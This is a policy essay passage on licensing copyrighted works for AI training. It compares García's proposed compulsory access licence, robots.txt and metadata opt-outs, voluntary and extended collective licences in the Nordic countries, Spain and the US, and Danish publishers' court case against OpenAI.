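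A veto is worth more to a novelist with a distinctive style, because a model trained without that writer's novels will probably imitate them less well. It is worth most to an owner as large as Universal, which used its bargaining power to keep the songs Udio generates inside Udio's own service.

### A licence designed to be unattractive

The power to refuse also lets an owner sell to one developer and shut out the rest. The law professor Kristelia García argues in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, that exclusive deals are giving the largest AI companies a lasting advantage. Start-ups can't match what OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay News Corp, or wait years for a court to decide whether copying the same articles is fair use. Open Future likewise observes that most licensing is between the largest developers and the largest owners.

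García proposes a "compulsory access license" that would start only after an owner had made an exclusive deal. After a period of exclusivity, which could last about six months, any developer could use the material at a statutory rate, and the owner could not refuse. The rate would be deliberately worse than a negotiated price in a well-functioning market. Lawyers call this a penalty default, a rule so unattractive that people make their own agreement to avoid it.

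Suppose a large developer would pay a newspaper $50 million a year for exclusive use of its archive, or $30 million if others could use it too. Ten small developers would each pay $1.5 million a year. The newspaper chooses the exclusive deal, because selling to everyone would earn it only $45 million. Now suppose García's licence applies, at $1 million a year for each developer, including the large one.

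| Newspaper's yearly income | Exclusive deal | Deals with all 11 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Without García's licence | $50 million | $45 million |
| With the licence, first year | $30.5 million | $45 million |
| With the licence, later years | $11 million | $45 million |

In the first year, the exclusive deal earns $25 million for six months, and the statutory licence then earns $5.5 million from 11 developers. Selling to everyone now pays better from the start. The small developers would rather pay $1 million than $1.5 million, but they can get the lower rate only if the newspaper makes an exclusive deal, which it now has good reason to avoid.

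Congress created the mechanical licence because of a similar fear about Aeolian, but applied it to every released song, even if no one had bought exclusive rights to it. García's licence would not apply to an owner who refused every developer.

The main weakness is what triggers the licence. A newspaper could sell its archive to three large companies for $30 million each and refuse everyone else. None of those deals would be exclusive, but start-ups would still be shut out. García also describes the licence as a fallback for when bargaining fails because of high transaction costs or very unequal power. That could cover the refused start-ups, but someone would have to decide when bargaining had failed.

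Some of the deals she worries about may not be exclusive. One of her examples is OpenAI's agreement with Reddit, but Reddit also sells its users' posts to Google. The licence would help most with archives behind paywalls, but only if it required owners to supply the files. The mechanical licence doesn't require owners to supply anything, because a musician can learn a song from a record.

### Between refusal and compulsion

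Other arrangements let owners refuse but change what happens if they do nothing. The table covers owners who object, owners nobody can identify, and developers too small to negotiate many contracts.

| | Unknown owner | Owner who objects | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Developers use the work for free | Can refuse, if developers notice and obey | Gets most works for free but must check for refusals |
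| Voluntary collective licence | Stays outside and earns nothing | Need not join | Gets many works through one contract, with gaps |
| Extended collective licence | The licence covers the work, and the society owes the owner a share | Must find out about the licence and leave it | Gets nearly all works of one kind through one contract |
| García's licence | Unaffected | Keeps the veto, unless the work is under an exclusive deal | Can use exclusively licensed works after about six months |

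The default matters because most owners do nothing. If a million images each had a different owner, and those owners behaved as Peukert assumes unpaid owners do, developers could use about 700 of the images under a rule that required consent and 980,000 under a rule that allowed use unless the owner objected.

### Why opting out is difficult

Under the EU's mining exception, website owners can opt out with robots.txt, a text file used to ask crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, and studies suggest that many crawlers ignore the file, according to Wolters Kluwer.

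Robots.txt also applies to a website rather than a work. If a song's lyrics appear on 40 websites and the publisher runs one of them, the publisher's file doesn't protect the copies on the other 39. Developers can also find songs in many forms, including lyrics, audio, video, sheet music for guitar, and pictures of sound waves. A website's owner can block all crawlers, but then people may no longer find the site through a search engine. The owner can instead block particular crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, but has to know their names.

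An owner could put the refusal in the file's metadata. The notice then travels with the work, but anyone who copies or converts the file may remove it. Developers would have to recognise many kinds of notice, because there is no standard format. Courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have also disagreed about what counts as a valid refusal.

Timing also matters, because removing one work's influence from a trained model is very hard without training it again. Owners also can't easily check whether developers have complied with a refusal. NOPA (2026), a Norwegian association of composers and lyricists, told the European Commission that the opt-out had proved ineffective at scale, both technically and legally.

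In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a compromise but agrees that it needs standard, machine-readable notices. Biga argues that copyright owners remain protected because they can sue over what a model produces. Such lawsuits would help a songwriter whose lyrics a chatbot repeats, but not composers who lose work to AI-generated music that copies no existing work.

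The European Commission is considering a central register of refusals. An author could register a book once, and developers would check the register wherever they found a copy. Developers would still have to recognise the book under a different title or in an extract, the kind of matching the MLC struggles with in music. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks any opt-out should be simple enough for people without legal or technical knowledge to use, and that they shouldn't have to repeat it for every company.

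Better opt-out technology would not get owners paid. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, has pointed out that an owner who does nothing receives no money. Opting out gives an owner only the chance to negotiate, which few individual authors can use. A Danish government Expert Group on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence wants Denmark to propose that mining require explicit consent if the opt-out isn't working by the end of 2026.

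### Licences that owners join

The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency, like Sweden's STIM, has announced a collective licence for AI that owners can choose to join. Such licences especially suit small developers. The law professor Daniel Gervais told the U.S. Copyright Office that a small user can't be expected to trace every owner, and that even a large owner wouldn't want an army of agents dealing with thousands of small users around the world. A start-up that wants Swedish music can make one contract with STIM instead of approaching its members separately.

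The societies have less power over large developers, which can deal directly with big publishers and labels. In the earlier example, a society of 300 composers couldn't stop the model, because the developer needs only 600 of the 1,000. A society of 500 could stop it, as long as its members didn't also make their own deals with the developer. Voluntary licences therefore give owners bargaining power only if enough of them join a society.

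### Licences that reach owners who never joined

An extended collective licence deals with this problem by including non-members. A society first has to show that it represents a substantial number of owners of a certain kind of work. It then negotiates a licence, and the law extends the terms to everyone else who owns that kind of work, unless they opt out. Unlike a compulsory licence, an extended licence leaves the price to negotiation, and the society can turn down a bad offer.

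Suppose a society represents 8,000 of a country's 10,000 novelists and agrees with a developer on a fee of $100 a year for each. The law extends the licence to the other 2,000. If 200 of them opt out, the developer pays $980,000 a year for the work of 9,800 novelists. Of this, $180,000 belongs to 1,800 people who never joined the society, and the society has to find them.

The Nordic countries invented this arrangement for radio and television around 1960 (Axhamn, 2025, *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning*). Public broadcasters had contracts with the music societies but also played songs by non-members, without checking. The societies promised to cover any claims for compensation, but the broadcasters were still breaking the law, so they asked for a compulsory licence. The owners' organisations rejected it as too great an intrusion on their rights,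 but accepted an extended licence because non-members could opt out and had a right to be paid. Axhamn thinks the same compromise could work for AI training.

On December 8, 2025, Denmark approved its first extended licence for AI, offered by the society Tekst & Node. The licence covers literary works in AI tools for internal use, such as teaching in primary schools or work inside a company (Foged, 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). It is much narrower than a licence to train a chatbot and sell it to the public.

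In November 2024 Spain's government published a broader proposal, a draft decree for extended licences to train general-purpose models. It withdrew the draft about two months later after authors' organisations objected. If an owner opted out, the developer would have had ten working days to stop using the work, but the draft did not explain how to do this with a finished model.

The Authors Guild suggested treating professionals and amateurs differently. Under its plan for the United States, writers would be paid for past training through an extended licence, and those who opted out could still sue. For future training, the extended licence would cover only works that people don't usually try to earn money from, while professional authors would license theirs through organisations that already represent them. This would protect the people most likely to care about refusing, but the society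 would still have the cost of paying millions of amateurs.

In Europe, national law can't override the text and data mining exception. Where it applies, a society offering an extended licence can charge only for works whose owners have already opted out of the exception. An owner who also wants to refuse the collective licence must opt out a second time. Developers can mine the work for free if the owner forgets the first opt-out, but an owner who forgets only the second still gets a share of the fee.

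Extended licences are therefore least useful in Europe to the people they are meant to reach. A society can tell its members to reserve their rights, as several Danish organisations have done. But a novelist who has never heard of the society has probably never reserved any rights, so the developer would owe that novelist nothing for mining. A developer working across the EU may also need a separate licence in each country, which would be especially hard for small developers.

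### Paying for what may already be free

The exception also raises doubts about what Nordic societies are selling. Five Nordic music societies adopted joint principles for AI licensing in June 2025, according to Koda's *Nordic music organisations* (2025). A position paper published by Stim maintains that developing and selling any AI model requires licences, and includes text and data mining "if and to the extent it applies".

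In *Licensing works for AI*, Still (2026), a legal adviser at Finland's finance ministry, considers it obvious that nobody needs permission for a use that an exception clearly covers. The adviser asks whether collecting societies that license such uses anyway are complying with the EU directive on collective rights management, which requires them to negotiate in good faith. The societies can answer that the exception's scope is still uncertain, so a licence provides legal security even if it later proves unnecessary. A large developer can pay lawyers to judge whether that security is worth the price, while a start-up or a school may just buy the licence.

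Users who aren't training AI models face similar demands. In *Apply AI?*, written for a group that campaigns for libraries, Wyber (2026) reports that Swedish collecting societies told universities not to use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise other people's works. Wyber warns that copyright owners could be paid three times for one article: by a university for access, by an AI company for the right to offer its service, and by the university again for using AI on the article.

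A society that represents nearly everyone can also charge too much. *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024), a presentation on extended licensing, mentions that Swedish broadcasters accused STIM of abusing its dominant position. A small developer couldn't license the same songs elsewhere, so regulators might have to review the price after all.

So far, the societies' bigger problem has been getting developers to negotiate. MLex, a news service on regulation, reported that most of the countries that answered an EU Council questionnaire blamed the scarcity of collective AI licences on developers' unwillingness to negotiate.

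Danish news publishers tried to bargain with OpenAI through their collecting society. When OpenAI wouldn't negotiate, the culture minister appointed a mediator in February 2025, but OpenAI refused to take part. The publishers have gone to court, as Rønde explained in *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court* (2026). They argue that OpenAI trained on their articles before Denmark adopted the mining exception in the summer of 2023, when no opt-out was available to them. If the court agrees, OpenAI may owe them for that training. For any later training that the exception covers, they would still need to show that they had validly opted out.
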